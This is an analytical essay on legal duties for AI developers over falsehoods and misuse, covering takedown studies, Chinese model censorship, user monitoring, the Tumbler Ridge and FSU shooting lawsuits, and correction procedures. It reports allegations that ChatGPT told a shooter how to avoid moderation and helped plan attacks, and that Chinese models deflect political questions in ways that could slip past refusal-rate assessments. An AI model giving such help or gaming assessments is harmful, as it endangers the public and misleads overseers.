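A company has a financial incentive to remove content before checking a complaint if checking costs money and wrongful removal costs almost nothing. Most of the evidence comes from copyright, because hosts have handled copyright notices for decades. Copyright claims are usually easier to check than accusations of embezzlement, so removal without checking may be even more common in defamation cases.

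The cleanest experiments use material that researchers know to be lawful. A review by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2021) describes several. In 2004 the Dutch group Bits of Freedom posted a famous 19th-century essay, long out of copyright, through ten internet providers and then sent each of them a false complaint. Seven removed the essay. Researchers at Oxford did the same with a passage by John Stuart Mill. A British provider deleted it without question, while an American one asked the complainant to declare, under penalty of perjury, a good-faith belief in the claim. With only one provider in each country, this is weak evidence that a small demand on complainants can discourage false claims.

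*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) later examined real notices, many of them sent by software, and found that a surprisingly high share were of questionable validity, whether people or software had written them. TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”* reports that Google acted on 97.5% of the requests it received. If the 28% and 97.5% figures describe similar requests, Google granted at least about nine in ten of the questionable ones. A questionable notice can still be justified, though. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objects that the notices had mostly gone to Google, so the 28% figure may not apply to other companies.

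Urban and colleagues also found that a few companies had replaced notice and takedown with techniques such as content filtering. This fits the model, in which a company with many complaints and expensive failures buys a filter. The repairs that AI companies have made after complaints also fit, such as OpenAI's block on Brian Hood's name and the keyword lists that Chinese developers improved during the 2026 campaign.

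In a study included in the Stanford review, Sharon Bar-Ziv and Niva Elkin-Koren examined 9,890 web addresses on Israeli sites that people had asked Google to remove from its search results under American copyright law. In 66% of the requests, the real complaint was damage to someone's reputation. People with such complaints evidently use whatever procedure removes a page fastest. But most of these requests came from one abusive sender, so a rule against repeated unfounded notices, like the one in the DSA, could have stopped much of the abuse. At least 88% of the genuine copyright requests concerned clear infringements, and only 5% concerned uses that were probably lawful.

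Mistaken removals can be corrected only if somebody objects. In a French government survey of people who had had an upload blocked by a platform, 58% challenged the most recent block and 56% of those challenges succeeded, so about a third got their material back. Americans seem less inclined to object. Jon Penney put hypothetical cases to 1,296 people, and only 34% said they would challenge a takedown they thought was wrong. Chatbot users have even less chance to object, because a filter that removes a true sentence about, for example, a mayor usually leaves no sign that anything is missing.

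Companies also appear to remove less content when wrongful removals cost them money. Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec tested this in an experiment where creators could challenge takedowns before an outside dispute body. Creators paid a deposit to bring a challenge, and the platform had to refund it if they won. The number of correct decisions rose significantly. The DSA's dispute bodies work similarly, since a platform that loses has to pay the fees.

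The best-known European figures are much harder to interpret. *An Assessment of Social Media Content Removal in France, Germany, and Sweden*, by The Future of Free Speech, found that between 87.5% and 99.7% of the deleted Facebook and YouTube comments were legal. Leuzinger, writing about the study, connects this with the threat of penalties. Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 gave platforms 24 hours to delete obviously illegal content, with fines of up to 50 million euros.

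But the comments came from ten large pages and channels run by media companies and politicians, who may have deleted many of the comments themselves. A newspaper can lawfully remove insults or spam from its page, and probably doesn't do so to avoid a fine. The share of deleted comments that were legal was also high in all three countries, although the German law applied in only one of them. And if hardly any comments are illegal to begin with, most deleted comments will be legal under almost any policy.

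The EU now collects platforms' explanations of their moderation decisions in a public database, which should help distinguish removals caused by legal pressure from those made under the platforms' own rules. According to *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026), most entries cite a breach of the platform's terms and conditions and give little further detail. A platform that fears legal liability can write broad terms and delete content under them, so removals caused by the law may appear in the database as enforcement of the platform's own rules.

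Researchers have studied the opposite mistake much less, where a company leaves unlawful content online after a valid complaint. The Stanford review attributes this partly to the fact that many of the studies come from people with a particular interest in free expression. The evidence therefore shows fairly well that companies often remove lawful material when someone complains, but not that victims generally get what they ask for.

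### What Chinese models refuse

Chinese AI companies face stronger legal pressure than any platform in these studies, and it applies to both the model and the filter around it. This pressure would probably lead their chatbots to avoid lawful subjects too. The chatbots do refuse many political questions, but a refusal can have several causes.

To isolate the effect of a request's political subject, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) changed the subject while keeping the request the same, and tested four Chinese models. Refusal was associated with requests that could help people organise, but was not limited to them. When asked to label the same kinds of text, the three models that did not refuse the task classed mere criticism as non-mobilising 95.2% of the time and recognised non-political organising in every case. Confusion about what a request involved is therefore unlikely to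 explain most of the refusals.

The paper also found that many evasions do not look like refusals. In Chinese, 23% of answers to political requests deflected the question, for instance by referring the user to official channels or hedging heavily, compared with 2% in English. China's national standard lets a model refuse at most 5% of the questions it should answer, and a model could meet that limit by deflecting if assessors don't count deflections as refusals.

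Differences between languages are weaker evidence when nothing else is held constant. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) asked models about political figures in several languages. Models from Chinese companies refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others, as one would expect under political pressure. But the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek refused most often in Arabic, as did Mistral, which is French. Claude and GPT, both American, refused more often in Chinese, which Beijing's rules can hardly explain. Some of the answers counted as refusals were only statements that the model did not know the person.

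However, the law can also cause gaps in a model's knowledge. Ge Chen, a law professor at Durham, explains in a chapter for Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) that Chinese rules also cover the data developers select for training, so they must remove politically sensitive material before training starts. A model trained on no text about a dissident will lack information about him rather than withhold it. In a test of the model's answers, this looks the same as a gap in an ordinary dataset.

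Companies' own policies also matter. When Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues first examined six leading AI systems in February 2024, they blamed broad and vague usage rules for unnecessary restrictions. By April 2025, some models had become more open. A better test of legal pressure would compare a Chinese company's downloadable model with its chatbot inside China, since both have the same training but only the chatbot has the filter. This would measure the effect of the filter, but not how the law had already changed the training.

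### Watching users for misuse

A developer can find the falsehoods a model generates by auditing the model, but it has to monitor users to find deliberate misuse. Developers run software over conversations, have staff review some of what it flags, and ban accounts.

OpenAI began publishing reports on malicious use in February 2024, and by October 2025 it had reported disrupting more than 40 networks that broke its rules. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used its model Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. Anthropic banned the accounts and built a new detector for similar activity.

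Developers' reports on misuse help other companies recognise the same methods, but they are poor evidence of how well monitoring works, because the developer chooses which cases to describe. A rising number of bans could result from more misuse, better detection or a stricter policy, and the count leaves out everyone the company missed. A ban can also be easy to get round by opening another account or switching to a competitor.

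Monitoring also reduces privacy, mostly for harmless users, because dangerous ones are so rare. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a service has 100 million users and 100 of them are planning an attack. Its software flags 90 of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of everybody else. It will flag about 10,000 harmless people, or more than 110 for each real attacker it flags. If the company passed every flag to the police, most reports would be about novelists, worried parents and people in distress. If its staff checked the flags first, they would have to read thousands of private conversations.

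### Lawsuits over a duty to warn

Two mass shootings have led to lawsuits over what a developer must do once it has, or could have had, evidence that a user is dangerous. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI should have told someone. Only a warning could have protected the victims, because banning an account just protects the service.

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed two family members at home and six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had flagged and banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 after she repeatedly described gun violence. Its staff considered calling the police but decided against it, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that she opened a second account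 after the ban.

Victims and their families sued OpenAI in California for negligence and for aiding and abetting the attack. Teachers, students and a principal filed further suits in September, alleging that OpenAI made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). British Columbia has also sued, alleging that OpenAI's leaders rejected their staff's recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

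OpenAI wants the courts of British Columbia to hear the cases because the witnesses and records are there. It also denies having had a duty to warn. American law recognises such a duty for psychotherapists in some circumstances, following *Tarasoff v. Regents*, a 1976 California decision. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that the therapist's duty arises when a patient makes a serious threat against a "readily identifiable person", and that its own position is different.

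The comparison has some force, though a therapist knows the patient, is trained to judge threats and sees a limited number of people, while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and cannot identify many of them with certainty. Those differences mattered less once OpenAI's staff had picked out one account and debated calling the police.

OpenAI also says that ChatGPT refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and advised her to seek professional help more than 500 times. It accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. According to IT之家, the magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT gave her tips on avoiding OpenAI's moderation and explained how to make 3D-printed gun parts. The number of refusals suggests the safeguards often worked, but it could also help the plaintiffs, because it means OpenAI's system repeatedly detected a problem with her requests and she could still use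 ChatGPT.

The other shooting took place at Florida State University in April 2025 and killed two people. State authorities say that ChatGPT told the accused man, Phoenix Ikner, when and where he would find the most people on campus and what gun and ammunition to use (Martin, 2026, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). He has pleaded not guilty. Vandana Joshi, the widow of one victim, sued OpenAI in May 2026. She argues that OpenAI should have designed ChatGPT to alert someone when police might need to investigate.

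CyberScoop's *Family of FSU shooting victim sues OpenAI Foundation for negligence* describes a complaint based on hundreds of the man's chats about earlier shootings, suicide, Hitler and how to operate particular guns. The family argues that together these chats were a clear warning, and that ChatGPT either "failed to connect the dots" or was never capable of it. They do not claim that anyone at OpenAI had noticed him before the attack.

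An OpenAI spokesman answered that ChatGPT had given factual responses using information widely available on the internet and had not encouraged anything illegal. Claims Journal (2026) reports that after the shooting OpenAI found an account it believed to be the suspect's and gave it to the police. In court, OpenAI has argued that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI has also argued that the constitutional right to free speech protects it, which Joshi disputes in Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

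The argument that the information was public is reasonable for a single answer, since anyone can look up when a student union is busy. It is weaker for the whole series of answers because the company, unlike a library book, keeps a record of one person asking about massacres, guns and crowds. Whether the company must have software that reviews that whole record is a question about what it should have known.

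The problem with the audit also arises in these two cases. OpenAI's monitoring identified the Canadian shooter, and its knowledge is now the plaintiffs' best evidence. In Florida, the company apparently noticed nothing and can argue that it could not have known. A competitor that never checked its users' conversations could make that argument in both cases, as could a developer of open-weight models, which never sees the conversations. If courts recognise a duty to warn only about users a company has already identified, they will give companies a reason not to monitor conversations.

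A duty that covered what the company should have known would remove that reason, but it would considerably reduce privacy. Companies would read more conversations and report more people, most of them harmless, because missing an attacker could hurt a company far more than making a needless report.

OpenAI's own rule is narrower. According to Claims Journal, the company has said it contacts the police if a chat points to an "imminent and credible risk" to other people, and consults mental health experts when a case is unclear. Eight months before the Tumbler Ridge attack, its staff could reasonably have doubted that violence was imminent. This is a weakness of the rule, since a person may plan an attack for months, and a company that has already closed their account may never see signs that the attack is imminent.

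Users' conversations can also become public in these lawsuits. On December 3, 2026, a federal judge in California refused to keep the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats sealed, apart from details such as instructions for making weapons. OpenAI had invoked the Stored Communications Act, which protects the privacy of electronic communications, but the judge found that the company had not shown that the Act applied to ChatGPT (Faisal, 2026, *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs*).

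As of early December, no court was known to have decided whether OpenAI owed anyone a warning in either case. Florida opened a criminal investigation in April 2026 and sued OpenAI in June, accusing it of aiding and abetting mass shooters, according to NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. Its attorney general also wants a new law that would impose heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitors on companies whose chatbots play a role in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. Of these measures, outside monitors would do the most to curb wilful ignorance, because a company could no longer decide alone how hard to look for misuse.

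## Who should carry the duty, and what could replace it

The plaintiffs in the lawsuits over the two shootings want to hold OpenAI responsible for crimes its users committed. Less deadly output raises the same question of whether the law should hold the company behind the model responsible or somebody else. The duty to pay for the harm and the duty to stop it from continuing can fall on different parties. The user who posted the fake embezzlement story can owe damages to the official, but he can't change the model or delete other people's copies.

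### When the model invents the falsehood

The case for making the developer responsible is strongest when nobody asked for the false statement, as when ChatGPT claimed that the Australian mayor Brian Hood had gone to prison. Shamov (2025), in *Rethinking Online Intermediary Liability in the Age of Generative AI*, an article about copyright, bases the company's responsibility on its control of the system, much as Cheng does for defamation. In Shamov's account, the user supplies the idea and the company's system determines the expression, but in Hood's case the user did not supply the idea either.

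The best reply is that a company can control a system without controlling each thing it produces. Hilbert makes this point with a comparison to a many-sided die, and Xu Wei by observing that nobody at an AI company reads an answer before the user does. This is a good reason not to demand damages for the first false answer from a company that took care, but it does little to excuse the company from acting once it knows which answer is wrong, because it can still make that answer less likely to recur.

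The developer also profits from the chatbot and can spread the cost of errors over its customers. If a service with 50 million subscribers did $5 million of harm a year, full compensation would cost each subscriber ten cents a year. However, a company that can pay for the harm may still be unable to repair the fault, and some developers, such as universities, earn nothing from their models.

The developer's clearest advantage is in repair. Suppose 500 firms have built chatbots on a model that generates accusations against Hood. Without the developer's help, he would have to find all 500 and persuade each to write a filter. The developer could fine-tune the model once and correct the answers of every firm's chatbot that moved to the new version. The repair might be imperfect, and some firms might keep the old version for months, but it would still cost much less than 500 separate repairs.

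Finally, Hood has nobody else to sue, and the lack of another defendant was one of the Munich court's reasons for holding Google directly liable. But a victim's need for a defendant does not prove that anyone was careless, and courts sometimes leave victims to bear their own losses. The argument is therefore stronger for an order to stop, which requires no fault, than for damages.

China's Supreme People's Court took a similar approach in 24 provisions on AI disputes, issued on September 7, 2026. The provisions guide judges in applying existing law and create no new law, according to the lawyer Zhao in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*. Liability generally depends on fault, and judges should consider how far each party could foresee and control the risk. A provider may be liable if it receives proper notice that its service is violating someone's personality rights, which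 include reputation, and does not act promptly. Victims can also seek an injunction when waiting could cause serious and irreversible harm, according to Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026). Under the general fault rule, courts could still hold a provider liable for a careless first error, as the Nanjing courts did with Baidu.

### When a user orders it

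A person chose the lie in the fake embezzlement story and published it. MLex's *Beijing court rejects AI defense in defamation case* (2026) reports a ruling against someone who spread an AI-generated video about a livestreaming company and argued that AI was its author. The court held that people must check AI content before they publish it, and ordered the defendant to apologize publicly on social media and pay compensation for economic losses. Under the Supreme People's Court's provisions, users may also be liable if they deliberately prompt a system to produce infringing content.

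Users who believed the chatbot also have a duty to check, so the duty covers some falsehoods the chatbot invented. But a user may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay, and suing him doesn't stop the next person from making the same request. The provider can help without being liable itself, for instance by keeping logs that a court can order it to disclose.

The developer's control matters again when misuse is predictable. Once X had put Grok's image editor beside people's photos, strangers were bound to use it to digitally undress them. Refusing to undress real people would prevent many such pictures without requiring anyone to judge whether a claim was true. A request for a story about a corrupt official is different because a novelist might make it too, and liars who are refused can use another tool or write the story themselves. Developers should therefore have a stricter duty for kinds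 of requests that they can recognise and that have few lawful uses.

Platforms should delete published copies, whoever wrote them, because AI companies don't have access to the platforms' servers. If an AI model wrote the content, the platform could fairly ask the company that developed it to share the cost. In the United States, Section 230 protects platforms from most defamation claims, so a duty to remove false stories would need its own statute, like the one for intimate images.

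Lawmakers can also hold several parties liable at once. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that Democratic and Republican US senators want makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when someone misuses the models. Their main example was cyberattacks. If the same liability covered defamation, the threat of prosecution would probably lead developers to block a lot of lawful writing about real people.

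### Small firms, open weights and private judges of truth

A duty that Google can meet with one department could ruin a three-person firm. In the earlier incentive model, complaints cost $100,000 a year, which might be a third of such a firm's payroll. Exempting small firms would solve this but hurt victims, since a false accusation is just as damaging when a small company's chatbot makes it. It seems better to ask small firms to do only what they can, which is to block the answer and pass the complaint to the developer.

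Open-weight developers have a stronger objection, because they cannot correct copies that others have downloaded. Feng would exempt them even after notice. The best reply is that the developer chose to release the model in a form it could never recall, so the law can fairly require more testing beforehand and a corrected version afterwards. A duty to recall every copy would in effect ban open release. With open-weight models, deliberate misuse is harder to prevent than invented falsehoods, because users can remove the safeguards.

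The hardest objection to answer is that a correction duty makes a private company judge what is true, while the penalty for not correcting gives it a financial reason to believe whoever complains. AI companies already judge what is true when they train models to be accurate, but no such penalty pushes them towards one side. The law could reduce this problem by covering only specific, checkable claims about a person, such as a conviction or a lawsuit, and by requiring evidence. Either side could then appeal to an independent body. The company has less information to go on when the misuse is deliberate, because a story requested as fiction misleads people only after someone publishes it as fact.

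### What other laws would do

Four other kinds of law could do some of this work. The table compares them on the same six points as the correction duties.

| Part of the duty | User liability in China | EU product liability | American post-sale duty to warn | Incident reporting in California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears it | The person who publishes the output or prompts for it | The manufacturer, including a software developer | The product's seller | Developers of the most powerful models |
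| What triggers it | Publishing a falsehood unchecked, or deliberately prompting for infringing content | A defect that causes injury, property damage or loss of data | A substantial risk that the seller knows or should know about | A "critical safety incident" |
| What the bearer must do | Apologise and pay | Pay | Warn people at risk, if the seller can identify and reach them | Report to the state |
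| By when | When the court orders it | No deadline for repairs | Within a reasonable time | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| How far it reaches | The user's own conduct | The injured person's losses | People whom the product could hurt | Catastrophic risks and some deaths or injuries |
| What failure costs | Enforcement of the judgment | Damages, even without fault | Damages for harm that a warning would have prevented | Up to $1 million per violation for the largest developers |

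The EU's new product liability rules apply to products that reach the market from December 9, 2026. Only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing them into national law by late summer, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). A chatbot already on sale may come under the rules after a substantial modification or update (Jones Day, *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026).

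The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software, including AI systems, as a product even when it runs in the cloud. A warning does not make a defective product safe, so disclaimers like those that helped OpenAI in Georgia would protect a company less. The manufacturer still owes the victim the full amount even if a third party's act contributed to the damage. Victims can also ask a court to order the company to disclose evidence, and the court must presume the product was defective if the company refuses.

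The rules on updates come closest to a correction duty. Normally a manufacturer is not liable if it shows that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It loses this defence if the product was still within its control and the defect came from its software, an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety. According to the preamble, the directive does not oblige anyone to supply updates, so a company may leave a dangerous fault unfixed, but it must pay for the resulting injuries.

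The directive also avoids punishing repairs, since releasing a better version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective. In the Hamm case, by contrast, the judges used the ease of the repair as evidence against the medical practice.

None of this would help Hood, because the directive covers death, personal injury, property damage and loss of data, but not damage to reputation. Pure economic loss is not enough to bring a claim either. Psychological harm counts if it is medically recognised, so someone made ill by a false accusation might try to sue. But the preamble excludes information from the definition of a product, so the claimant would have to argue that the defect lay in the AI system and not in the sentence it produced.

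The directive does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, though a large company that publishes a model's weights for commercial reasons may not qualify for this exemption. A company that builds exempt software into its own commercial product is liable for the software's defects. This puts the burden on a firm that can still correct its own service.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 that would have made fault easier to prove under national law, but withdrew it in 2025. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed the Socialist MEP Brando Benifei about the gaps this left, including how to assign responsibility among the companies involved in an AI system. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports on the European Parliament's debate on the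 subject on October 22, 2026. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes at home. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, answered that the AI Act is already a full rulebook. Her answer is weak for defamation, since the Act gives victims no right to a correction. Van Sparrentak's comparison doesn't help those victims much either, because a law modelled on liability for faulty chargers would probably cover injuries but not damage to reputation.

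In American law, post-sale duties partly fill the gap left by judging a product at the time of sale. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the law that many courts follow in part, a seller should warn customers after a sale if a reasonable seller would. A chatbot provider could do this more easily than a toaster maker, because it can show a message to every account. But the duty concerns harm to people or property, so it suits dangerous medical advice better than a false conviction. The duty to recall is narrower still, applying only if a government directive requires a recall, or if the seller starts one voluntarily and then carries it out carelessly.

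Incident-reporting laws serve regulators more than victims. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers events such as death or injury caused by loss of control over a model. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, but neither law would require a report about Hood.

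California also requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. A similar rule could require them to measure and publish how often their models generate false criminal accusations against private people. This would help victims who never learn they were accused, but it would not correct any particular accusation.

### A dispute procedure borrowed from credit reports

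Some legal scholars want to adapt American credit-reporting rules to AI defamation, according to Digital Watch's *Defamation risks emerge in Google AI chatbot lawsuit*. Credit agencies sell lenders and employers reports on people's debts. Like chatbots, they provide information about millions of people who are not their customers, and an error can keep someone from getting a loan or a job.

Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, when a person disputes an entry in their report, the credit reporting agency must investigate free of charge, normally within 30 days, and notify whoever supplied the information within five business days. If the entry proves inaccurate, or the agency cannot verify it, the agency must correct or delete it. It must also maintain reasonable procedures to keep deleted information from reappearing. If the person asks, the agency must notify anyone they name who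 received the report in the past six months, or in the past two years if it was for a job.

The rule on unverifiable information would work particularly well against invented falsehoods. If OpenAI searched for a source saying that Arve Hjalmar Holmen murdered his sons and found none, it would have to stop its chatbot from making the claim, and nobody would need to prove his innocence. The same rule would have settled Hood's and Wolf River's complaints. It could sometimes remove a true accusation that has no available source, but a chatbot should rarely, if ever, make such accusations.

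A case like Sergii Grybniak's would be harder, because the regulator did accuse him of fraud, although no court had upheld the accusation. The Act lets people add a short statement to their file when an investigation does not resolve the dispute. A chatbot could likewise explain that the regulator accused Grybniak of fraud and that he settled without admitting it. Investors would learn more from that explanation than from a filter that hid his name.

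A credit agency can correct a single entry in a file, but an AI developer has to change how a model behaves, so a successful dispute would need to end with tests of many differently worded questions. Thirty days is also a long time to leave a spreading falsehood uncorrected. American consumer groups have complained for years that credit agencies reduce disputes to short codes and accept the lender's answer, and an AI company might similarly let its model dismiss complaints about itself.

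The US Constitution could also limit the procedure. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), the Supreme Court gave a false credit report less protection than speech on matters of public concern. A chatbot's answers about a mayor would have a stronger claim to protection. The procedure would therefore be easier to defend in court when used by private people, who also have fewer other ways to answer an accusation. It would do little about deliberate misuse, because the harmful copy is usually on someone else's platform.

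### A duty to tell the truth

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) propose a much broader duty in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* They argue that providers should have to reduce "careless speech", meaning confident and plausible answers that contain factual errors, misleading references or biased information, through open, democratic processes. Each error may be small, but over time these errors could damage science, education and the shared knowledge that democracies depend on. The researchers find only limited truth duties in EU law, mostly for particular sectors, so they also draw on the duties of scientists, teachers, archives and libraries, and on the German autocomplete case against Google.

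This duty would apply before anyone complained and would not require an identifiable victim. It could cover a wrong date for a battle, which falls outside defamation law, and false accusations that their victims never discover. It would also give companies a reason to improve training rather than only filter names.

If developers had a duty to ensure truthful outputs, someone would have to enforce it, and under a rule like China's April 2023 draft, a regulator could punish accurate criticism of the government as untrue. The duty would be easier to defend if, like the final Chinese text, it required only steps towards accuracy, such as measuring error rates, linking claims to sources and marking uncertain answers. A court could check whether a developer had taken those steps without deciding every historical dispute. The steps would not stop a user from asking the model for a fake news story,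 because the model would be following instructions rather than making a claim of its own.

### How a divided duty could work

Shamov would give companies different duties at each stage, such as using lawful training data, designing safer models, and running filters and complaint systems after launch. Meeting these duties would count as a defence or reduce liability. A law on false statements could similarly divide the work of correction by stage and base compensation on fault.

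Suppose a travel company's chatbot, built on a model rented from a developer, tells a customer that Hood went to prison. Hood sends the travel company a complaint with evidence that he was the whistleblower. The travel company, as the provider, would have three days to block the accusation in its own chatbot and pass the complaint to the developer. The developer would then have 30 days to investigate, repair the model or supply a filter to all its customers, and test the result in several languages. The travel company would show a correction to users whose stored conversations contain the claim.

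If someone had posted the claim on a social network, the network would decide whether to remove it and would tell the developer that its model might be the source. Hood, the person who posted it and the companies could all appeal to an independent body. For deliberate misuse, the user would owe damages, the provider would deal with the account, and the developer would have to act only when complaints revealed a recognisable kind of abuse.

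One weakness of this division is that the travel company could blame the model while the developer blamed the company's instructions. The EU's product liability directive handles a similar problem by letting a victim claim the full amount from either of two liable companies, which then settle the shares between themselves. A correction law could likewise make the first company Hood contacts responsible for his complaint until another confirms that it has taken over.

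Passing complaints on to the developer also spreads mistakes. A corrupt official who fooled the travel company would stop only its chatbot from mentioning his crimes, whereas fooling the developer would stop all 500 chatbots. The developer should therefore require stronger evidence than the provider does, and the provider's quick block should expire if the developer rejects the complaint.

With an open-weight model, the travel company would have to correct its own copy, and nobody could correct one on a private computer.

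The procedure would still depend on somebody noticing the falsehood and complaining. Mandatory audits, with questions chosen by an outsider, could find some of the falsehoods that nobody reports.
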